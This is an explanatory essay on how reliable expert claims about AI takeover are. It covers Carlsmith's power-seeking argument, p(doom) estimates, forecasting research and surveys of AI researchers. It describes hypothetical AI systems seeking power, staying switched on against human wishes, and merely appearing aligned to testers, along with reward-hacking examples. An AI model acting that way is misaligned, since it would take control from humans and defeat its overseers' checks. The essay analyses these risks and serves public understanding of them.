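# How Reliable Is Expert Commentary on AI Catastrophe, and Why Do Academics Take AI Takeover Seriously?

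## Who warns of AI catastrophe, who dismisses it, and what they claim

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Some well-known computer scientists, philosophers and company researchers think it likely enough to need urgent attention, and a few think it almost certain. Others with similar credentials find it implausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, uses the related phrase "loss of control" to mean that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the review, expert opinion on how likely this is "varies greatly". For *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, The Conversation asked five academics that question, and three said no.

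### Terms

Existential risk is broader than takeover. It covers human extinction and any other permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody can ever remove. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes it from catastrophic risk by whether humanity could recover. The Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, was catastrophic but not existential because Europe recovered. A takeover could be existential even if everybody survived, and humanity could die out without a takeover, for instance in a pandemic that somebody engineered with an AI system's help. Speakers often conflate these outcomes.

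P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The phrase began as shorthand on internet forums and reached the newspapers in 2023.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The boundary between them varies with the definition used. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts using a definition that requires AGI to outperform the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, which many people would already call superintelligence.

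Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Misalignment comes in degrees, most of them harmless. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the takeover argument, gives the deliberately silly example of a system that would be misaligned because it values humans drinking green tea slightly too much (Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*).

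### The takeover argument

Thorstad takes his target from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Running the last two together gives five steps:

1. Developers become able, at a bearable cost, to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that confers power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion). These systems make and carry out plans, and they model accurately what gaining power over people would achieve.
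2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways proves much harder than building ones that sometimes would, but that look good enough to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power, with serious effects. Carlsmith suggests damage of more than a trillion dollars as the mark.
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control, and this amounts to an existential catastrophe.

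The third step reflects how developers make these systems. They reward behaviour during training and hope the system picks up the goal they had in mind, rather than writing the goal in directly. Thorstad reports some small failures of this method. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests once keys were plentiful.

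The fourth step relies on instrumental convergence, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. Some intermediate aims, such as getting money, getting computing power and staying switched on, help with almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The argument does not require AI to hate humans. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on the subject, dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction. It thought the danger was indifference, because humans need scarce resources to live and an AI system could use those resources for something else.

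Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied these probabilities to get the chance that all the premises are true. A reader who strongly doubts one premise can therefore accept all the others and still reach a low overall probability. Carlsmith's own overall estimate was about 5% in 2021 and over 10% a year later.

### From Turing to September 2026

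In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing concluded that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas by Muehlhauser, 2012). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), another British mathematician, I. J. Good, described an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Such machines would design all later ones. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

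Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made a long, systematic case for the worry and brought it to general readers. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Later that month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

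By the summer of 2026, the warnings were coming from inside AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI developers (more than 1,300, by another count) asked for tools to deliberately slow development. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, with a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Senior colleagues publicly agreed with him, and within days US senators were discussing human extinction.

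### Who is speaking

People who speak about AI catastrophe have different sources of authority. Builders of AI systems, such as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, see models before the public does and know how they are trained. Academic computer scientists also know the methods, often without a stake in one company's product. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a standard AI textbook, worries about machines that take instructions too literally. In his example, a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials.

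Philosophers and risk scholars claim to be skilled at analyzing arguments, but they still disagree with one another. Thorstad grants that power would be useful for many goals, but denies that the leading arguments show AI agents would pursue it to the point of ruining humanity.

Scholars of technology and society study how people use machines and what companies say about them. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes about technology and working life, answered the Anthropic researchers with an essay titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Forecasters have a record of predictions that others can score. Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, put p(doom) at 5–10% in 2025. Among public intellectuals from other fields, Carlsmith's report cites the physicist Stephen Hawking as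 one who worries and the psychologist Steven Pinker as one whose objections need an answer.

Many people fit more than one description. Hinton is a retired professor, a former Google researcher and a Nobel laureate in physics. Yann LeCun, probably the best-known person who dismisses the risk, was chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs. It isn't obvious which of these roles a listener should weigh when either of them speaks.

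### Four kinds of statement

It also matters whether a speaker is reporting what colleagues believe, giving a probability, making an argument or demanding a policy. Hubinger's reply to Coxon, printed in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), includes the first three in about fifty words. Hubinger reports that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", gives a personal estimate of over 10% within the next decade, and offers part of an argument, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Coxon's thread came close to a policy demand, saying that stopping a global race could require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*).

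Readers who encounter these claims together will tend to accept them all if one seems credible. People inside the companies may well be sincerely afraid, but their sincerity does little to support an estimate of 10%, and the estimate doesn't show whether a ban would work.

A report of colleagues' beliefs is the easiest of the four to check, because somebody can ask the colleagues. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. A confidential staff survey could confirm or refute that in a week. Coxon's own account needs some care, because its opening claim that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade can be true only of some of them. Coxon later complains that many at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

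Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate takes many forecasts. If a forecaster gives a hundred different events a 10% chance each, about ten of them should happen. Human extinction is a single event, so a forecast of it can't be checked this way, and nobody would be left to check it if it happened. Survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If humanity is still alive in 2036, a person who had put the chance of extinction by then at 10% gave that outcome a 90% chance, and a person who had said zero gave it 100%, so the result favours the second person by a ratio of only ten to nine.

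An argument should be judged by its premises and the steps between them, whoever makes it. Thorstad's objection to the fourth step doesn't depend on any opinion about the mood at Anthropic, and a reader can check it without knowing who he is.

Policy demands require more than beliefs about the danger. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies a book by two advocates of a halt, treats even a 5% chance of killing everyone as far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI. That conclusion depends on the unstated assumptions that a shutdown would hold in every country that matters, that it would lower the risk instead of postponing it, and that the safety gained would be worth more than the benefits lost. People with nearly the same beliefs about the danger can therefore make different choices. Coxon resigned, while Hubinger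 stayed and wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best".

### What the numbers refer to

Stated values of p(doom) cover almost the entire scale. The lowest in Grey and Segerie's list are from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, at 0%, and LeCun, at under 0.01%. The highest is from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety. His figure is 99% in Field's paper, 99.9% in Grey and Segerie's list and 99.99% in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is a hundred times higher at 99% than at 99.99%.

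| Speaker | Stated probability | Of what | By when | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yann LeCun | effectively zero | existential catastrophe | no date quoted | Field |
| Joseph Carlsmith | about 5%, later over 10% | permanent disempowerment by power-seeking AI | 2070 | Carlsmith |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | death of all humans | within a decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | within three decades | The Conversation |
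| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date quoted | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | existential catastrophe | no date quoted | Field |

Some of this spread is real disagreement about what AI is. Field found that experts' beliefs cluster around two views of future AI, either as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves or as an agent that will develop its own drives, including self-preservation. LeCun and Yampolskiy fit this pattern. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, so the sizes of the two groups are uncertain.

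The rest of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, is the clearest case. Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) reported Christiano's estimate for a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gave a 50% chance of doom. Both figures roughly match a breakdown that Christiano had published in April 2023:

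- 22% for an AI takeover
- 11% for a takeover in which most humans die
- 20% for most humans dying, from any cause, within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete
- 46% for humanity somehow ruining its future irreversibly in those same ten years

Grey and Segerie list Christiano at 46% and Hinton at 10–20%, which makes Christiano look at least twice as pessimistic, but their estimates for the narrower risk of people dying are close. Christiano also asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% another.

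The estimates are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. Hubinger's 10% covers one decade and Hinton's 10–20% covers three. If the yearly risk stayed constant, which nobody claims it would, 10% a decade would add up to 27% over thirty years, so Hubinger's estimate would imply the higher risk. Some speakers also adjust their estimates for what others think. Hinton has put his own impression above 50%, and arrives at 10–20% only after allowing for the opinions of colleagues who worry less.

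Axios observes that in an AI lab, a 10% chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the field hear it as they would a 10% chance that a plane will crash. Hinton, whose estimate journalists quote more than almost any other, told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". LeCun, who thinks the risk is very low, also calls them wild guesses.

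## When an expert's judgement deserves trust

Professionals can be excellent at one part of their work and no better than amateurs at a neighbouring part, and neither they nor their listeners can easily tell where the expertise ends. Hinton and LeCun can therefore have spent decades working on neural networks and still only be able to guess at the risk.

### Two conditions for reliable intuition

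The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views of expertise. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually think of a single course of action, imagine carrying it out, and act on it if it seems to work. Long experience made that first idea a good one. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he knew how each would perform, but results from the training school indicated that the assessments were almost worthless. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two tried to work out what separates these cases, and were surprised to agree about most of it.

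They start from the idea that intuition is recognition. A person notices a cue, the cue brings back something from memory, and the memory contains the answer. Such a hunch deserves trust when two conditions hold:

1. The environment is regular, so that what people can observe has a stable relationship to what happens next.
2. The person has had enough practice to learn these regularities, with quick and clear feedback.

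Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands but reliably find the better bets.

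Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them, so the hunches kept coming true.

An expert's confidence is not much help in deciding whether to trust their judgement. According to Kahneman and Klein, people often feel confident because their information is consistent, even when it is flimsy and repetitive. They also think professionals are usually better at some parts of their work than others, which they call "fractionated expertise". For example, an auditor who is good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud.

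### Building AI, forecasting AI and forecasting a takeover

The two conditions give different answers for three things that AI experts do.

Building AI systems comes closest to firefighting. A researcher who changes a training method can often measure the effect within days and try again, hundreds of times over a career. An experienced engineer's hunch that a training run will fail therefore deserves weight. But expertise is fractionated here too. Tests give clear feedback on whether a model solves more problems but much poorer feedback on whether it has the goal its developers intended, because a model that has only learned to look good to its testers can get the same results. This difficulty is the third step of Carlsmith's argument.

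Forecasting AI progress is harder. Some trends are fairly regular, such as performance improving with more computing power, but a new method can break them. Feedback takes months or years, and people who never write their forecasts down get hardly any. Tournaments that score AI forecasts provide some of the missing feedback.

Forecasting a takeover fails the second condition, since no takeover has happened and nobody has had practice predicting one. It probably does badly on the first as well. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasting close to impossible, and a takeover forecast has to cover politics as well as technology. Even long-range forecasts of more ordinary events rarely produce usable feedback. Open Philanthropy found that past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to assess for accuracy.

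So no stated p(doom), high or low, can rest on skilled intuition about takeovers, though any of the figures could still be right. The two conditions apply to intuition, and a forecaster can also earn trust through the reasons they give. Researchers can check some of the steps in that reasoning, for instance by testing whether present systems seek power.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A score of an expert's forecasts is a better guide than the expert's confidence. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

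Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Ann gives every event a 50% chance. Ben gives five events an 80% chance each, and four of them happen. He gives the other five a 20% chance each, and one of them happens. Cara divides the events into the same two groups as Ben, but gives each event in the first group a 100% chance and each event in the second a 0% chance.

| Forecaster | Sum of squared gaps | Brier score |
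| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Cara | 8 × 0² + 2 × 1² = 2.0 | 0.20 |

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ann's forecasts are useless because, unlike Ben's, they don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. Cara knows as much as Ben but scores worse because she is overconfident.

The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that the best political experts had given Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of victory in 2016, while the most overconfident had gone as high as 95% or 98%. Clinton lost, so a 70% forecast gets a score of 0.49 and a 98% forecast gets 0.96. However, one election can't show who is well calibrated.

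### Tetlock's study of political experts

Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. In *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, he describes the test as a series of small tournaments held between 1984 and 2003. The 284 participants included government officials, professors and journalists, and their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian.

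Accounts of the number of forecasts differ. Tetlock's summary gives 28,000 predictions, and Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, give about 29,000. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports 82,361. That figure is probably higher because most questions had three possible outcomes, each of which needed its own probability. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,500. CNN Money also says the project took seven years, which doesn't fit Tetlock's own dates.

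Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock typically asked experts whether, for example, a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Each expert divided ten points among the three answers. Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which Ben has and Ann lacks.

The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance, and usually less accurate than simple rules that extrapolate from the past. Kahneman and Klein add that the experts forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Experts who relied on one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas, especially in long-term forecasts within their own speciality. This should worry anyone who derives a confident forecast about AI from a single principle, whether it is that intelligent agents seek power or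 that machines are only tools.

Experts with the biggest media profiles tended to forecast less accurately than their less prominent colleagues. *Expert political judgment* reports that people who argued in an "on the one hand, on the other" style were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). Both correlations are modest, and the second accounts for about 8% of the variation between experts. Tetlock thinks that cause runs both ways, since overconfident people are more quotable and also seek more attention. In a newspaper article, *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock names "boom and doom pundits" as the most reliable over-claimers, which covers both ends of the AI debate. Fame is a reason to be somewhat more careful with Hinton and LeCun, but it is only weak evidence that either is wrong.

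The economist Bryan Caplan objects, in Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, that Tetlock left out questions that experts would find too easy. The results therefore show that experts are overconfident about disputed questions, but are weak evidence about their reliability on questions their field has settled. I think Caplan is right, but his objection gives little reason to trust forecasts of AI takeover, which are highly disputed.

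Tetlock has also found that specialists sometimes have an advantage over long periods. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Their follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, presents this as evidence against the common claim that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists. Kahneman and Klein's verdict that long-range political forecasting is impossible now looks too strong. But the nuclear specialists had decades of weapons programmes to learn from.

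### How a layperson can choose between experts

People who don't know a subject well enough to judge a claim have to judge the experts who make it. In the philosophy paper *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

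Experts' arguments are harder for laypeople to assess than they seem, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether they are true. A layperson can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves serious ones unanswered, and can treat this as a sign of who knows more. This sign is fallible, because practised debaters can look well informed when they aren't.

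An expert's interests are easier to find out. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for outsiders to spot. If researchers across a field exaggerate their evidence to attract funding, for example, their agreement with each other doesn't make their claims more trustworthy.

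Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. People who don't understand a subject can still check whether an expert has been right about it, because a claim can be esoteric at one time and obvious later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, a layperson can't judge a forecast that an AI system will pass a certain exam by 2028, but can read the result in 2028. For takeover itself, a track record has to come from related predictions like this one.

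The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that laypeople can't settle expert disputes themselves, but questions whether judging the experts' credibility will reliably give them a better justified belief. I'd therefore expect any single cue about an expert's credibility to help only a little.

### How much five experts add to one

Agreement between experts is the cue that readers of open letters about AI see most often, and its value depends on how the experts came to agree. Suppose a listener starts with a 5% probability that the danger is real, and five experts then say that it is. Suppose also that each expert would have a 60% chance of saying so if the danger were real and a 30% chance if it weren't.

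It is easiest to work in odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. If the experts are independent, given the truth of the matter, each testimony doubles the odds:

- Five doublings: 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32
- New odds: 32 to 19
- New probability: 32 / (32 + 19) = 32/51, or about 63%

If all five are repeating one source, the listener has really heard one testimony:

- One doubling: 2
- New odds: 2 to 19
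- New probability: 2 / (2 + 19) = 2/21, or about 9.5%

Goldman proves that once a listener has heard one expert, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. A follower who always agrees therefore adds nothing, and neither does someone who agrees 40% of the time whether the claim is true or false.

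Real cases lie in between. If each of the last four experts multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 2, the probability comes to about 18%. The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose each expert is half as likely to deny the danger if it is real as if it is not. Five independent denials would then cut the 5% to about 0.16%, but five that repeat one source would cut it only to 2.6%.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle does not hold in general. It could fail, for example, when listeners are unsure how good the original source is, as they usually are. If four capable people looked for a reliable source and all chose the same one, their choice is some evidence that the source is reliable. The 9.5% is therefore best read as the result when the other four exercise no judgement.

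It therefore matters how an AI expert came to hold a belief. The senior Anthropic researchers who agreed with Coxon share an employer and talk to one another, so their statements are weaker evidence than the same number from people with no connection to one another. But they also see unreleased models, so they aren't just repeating one another. A researcher who reads Carlsmith's argument, tries hard to refute it and fails adds more evidence than one who signs a letter because Hinton did.

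### Which field owns the question of AI takeover?

Expertise in one subject can also give someone false authority in another. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, describes trespassers as experts who judge questions in a field where they lack competence. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical researchers who tested such doses did not find the benefit he claimed.

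On Ballantyne's account, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Some questions need evidence or skills from several fields, and Ballantyne calls them hybridized. To explain the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for instance, researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. AI takeover is hybridized to an extreme degree, as Carlsmith's five steps make clear:

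| Step | What a judge of it needs to understand | Nearest fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly capable systems become affordable | how AI abilities grow | machine learning |
| Strong incentives to use them | competition between companies and states | economics, political science |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that look safe | how training shapes a system's goals | machine learning, AI safety research |
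| Some deployed systems seek power | which aims serve many goals, and what real systems do | philosophy, machine learning |
| Humanity permanently loses control | how governments, armies and infrastructure hold up or fail | security studies, history, computer security |

Hinton is an expert on the question in the first row and much of the third, but has no special standing on the last. A scholar of military power is in the opposite position. Anyone who gives a single p(doom), even a very low one, is judging some questions outside their expertise.

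AI safety researchers have perhaps the best claim to expertise on the whole question, because some of them study all five steps. But people rarely choose that career unless they already take the danger seriously, so their agreement about it is weaker evidence than it would be in a field that people enter for other reasons. A critic might even dismiss the field as bogus, as most scientists dismiss astrology. Ballantyne accepts that this could justify trespassing, but warns that outsiders are bad at recognising a worthless field.

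Trespassers have two other defences. They can say that their own field's evidence settles the matter, but then they need to explain why informed people still disagree. They can also say that their skills carry over, which experiments support only to a limited extent. Schoolboys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than others to hit an underwater target when experimenters changed its depth. But people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same underlying structure. Likewise, skill at designing neural networks may not help someone predict how governments behave, and a philosopher's skill with arguments may not help them predict what training does to a model.

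Ballantyne recommends learning the other field, answering only a narrower question, or working with people from that field who can test one's answer. An expert can also speak conditionally. For example, a machine learning researcher can say how hard it would be to control a superhuman system if companies built one, and leave others to judge whether companies will build one.

Critics think Ballantyne is too strict. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but also need to know how and to whom to defer. In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith objects that Ballantyne never shows that trespassing is bad for society on balance. Smith's objection is strong for AI takeover, because almost nobody has all the competences needed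 to discuss it without trespassing. It seems better to let trespassers speak and to discount what they say outside their competence.

### Four tests for a commentator

The research supports four questions to ask of anyone who makes a confident statement about AI takeover, in either direction.

1. Does the speaker have competence relevant to this particular claim? A Nobel Prize or a senior job at an AI company counts for the steps it bears on. *Epistemic Trepassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that judges and jurors can often recognise trespassing from a witness's credentials and track record.
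2. Does the speaker have a track record? It should consist of dated predictions, precise enough to score, on questions as close to the claim as possible. Being right once about neural networks in general is weak evidence, and a list of successes that the speaker chose is weaker still.
3. What does the speaker stand to gain or lose? Money, status and loyalty to colleagues all count, and they can favour alarm as well as reassurance. An interest lowers the weight of a person's word but doesn't refute an argument.
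4. Does the speaker give an argument that others can check? The premises should be explicit enough for specialists in different fields to test the ones they understand. For takeover this test has to carry the most weight, because no one's intuition has had the practice it would need and no one's track record includes a takeover.

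## What surveys of AI researchers measure

The two best-known surveys of AI researchers led to headlines that look contradictory. In January 2024, news outlets reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In 2026, a team at University College London (UCL) reported that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The same person could easily have contributed to both figures, because someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about something else. The headlines also depend on who is invited, who replies, how the questions are worded, which average is used and how the press reports the results.

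The 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has published results from nearly identical surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who study the place of science in society. They ran their survey in June and July 2024.

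### Who got an invitation

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of those addresses worked. Its 2022 survey had gone only to a random half of the researchers who published at two of those conferences, and 738 people replied. Researchers from the four added venues held similar opinions to the rest, so adding those venues probably doesn't explain differences between the two surveys.

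The UCL team sampled from an even broader population, which included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. They started from 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing posted to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. About 5% of respondents said their job involves AI only slightly or not at all.

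Neither population consists of people who study AI takeover, and a typical member is an expert on only some of Carlsmith's five steps. Both populations also have gaps. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts left out the two main conferences on AI ethics. The UCL questionnaire was available only in English, and 8% of the respondents who named a country work in China. Both surveys miss company researchers who no longer publish, although some of them see the most advanced models first.

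### Who answered

Most people who receive a survey ignore it. AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15% and the UCL team reports 7.6%, but both rates count everyone who started the questionnaire. The UCL rate falls to 4.3% if only usable responses are counted. Many people never finished, and the team excluded another fifth for not ticking a consent box.

| Stage | AI Impacts, October 2023 | UCL, June to July 2024 |
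| --- | --- | --- |
| Invited | 18,459 (working addresses) | 99,516 |
| Started | 2,778 (15%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | about 2,640 (14%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Usable | no separate figure | 4,260 (4.3%) |
| Answered the main question about risk | 2,704 (15%) | 3,718 (3.7%) |

In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of those who answered the main question gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. The share among all the researchers invited could be anywhere from about 8%, if everyone who didn't answer would have given a lower probability, to about 94%, if they all would have given at least 5%. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range takes evidence about how the researchers who didn't answer differ from those who did.

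AI Impacts has collected a fair amount of evidence on whether the researchers who answered its survey differ from those who didn't. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It offered everyone $50, after a pilot in which paid invitations got a much higher response. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the extinction questions. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate biases the results in the opposite direction.

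Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have filled in the questionnaire out of zeal, and their median probability of extinction or something similar was also 5%, so it is hard to believe that worried enthusiasts produced the headline figure. But if people who have thought little about the subject give the same median as the whole sample, the 5% doesn't look like the product of professional expertise.

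It's harder to tell how many sceptics stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part, telling Scientific American that many of them were asked from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace replies that only about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and that extinction first comes up on the third page. That limits how many people left for Dietterich's reason, but it doesn't cover those who recognised the survey and never opened it. Mitchell, who didn't reply either, suspected that junior researchers would be overrepresented because they get less email. That would do little harm, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports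 that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes.

The UCL team did not pay respondents and sent two reminders. It assumes there was some self-selection among them. Grace criticises the team for its low response rate and for not reporting any effort to measure the resulting bias, and both criticisms seem right. The 2026 paper clearly explains the team's choice of population, although Grace thought the choice was not transparent.

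### How the wording changed the answers

AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in two ways. One was a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist one day and give probabilities adding up to 100% for five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

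The other question was about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions, which differed only in the cause and the time limit.

| Cause and time limit, in AI Impacts' words | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
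| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" ... "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| *For comparison:* "extremely bad" effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Dietterich objects that respondents had to assume for some questions that such machines will be built, which not every researcher accepts. This is a fair objection to the question with five effects, but the extinction questions don't require this assumption. Someone who thinks the machines are impossible could have answered zero to those questions, and their medians are no lower.

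The three versions also show how loosely people hold these probabilities. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so its probability should be no higher than the probability for AI advances in general. Instead, its median was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. The gap in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the more specific phrase brought a vivid story to mind. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is reasonable for judging whether many researchers see a real risk, but too generous for anyone who wants to use the exact number.

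Wording affected the answers about timing much more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than humans by 2047, but the chance reached 50% for every occupation only in 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. The form of the answer also mattered. The result was 17 years when people named the number of years until high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing, and 34 years when they gave probabilities for fixed dates.

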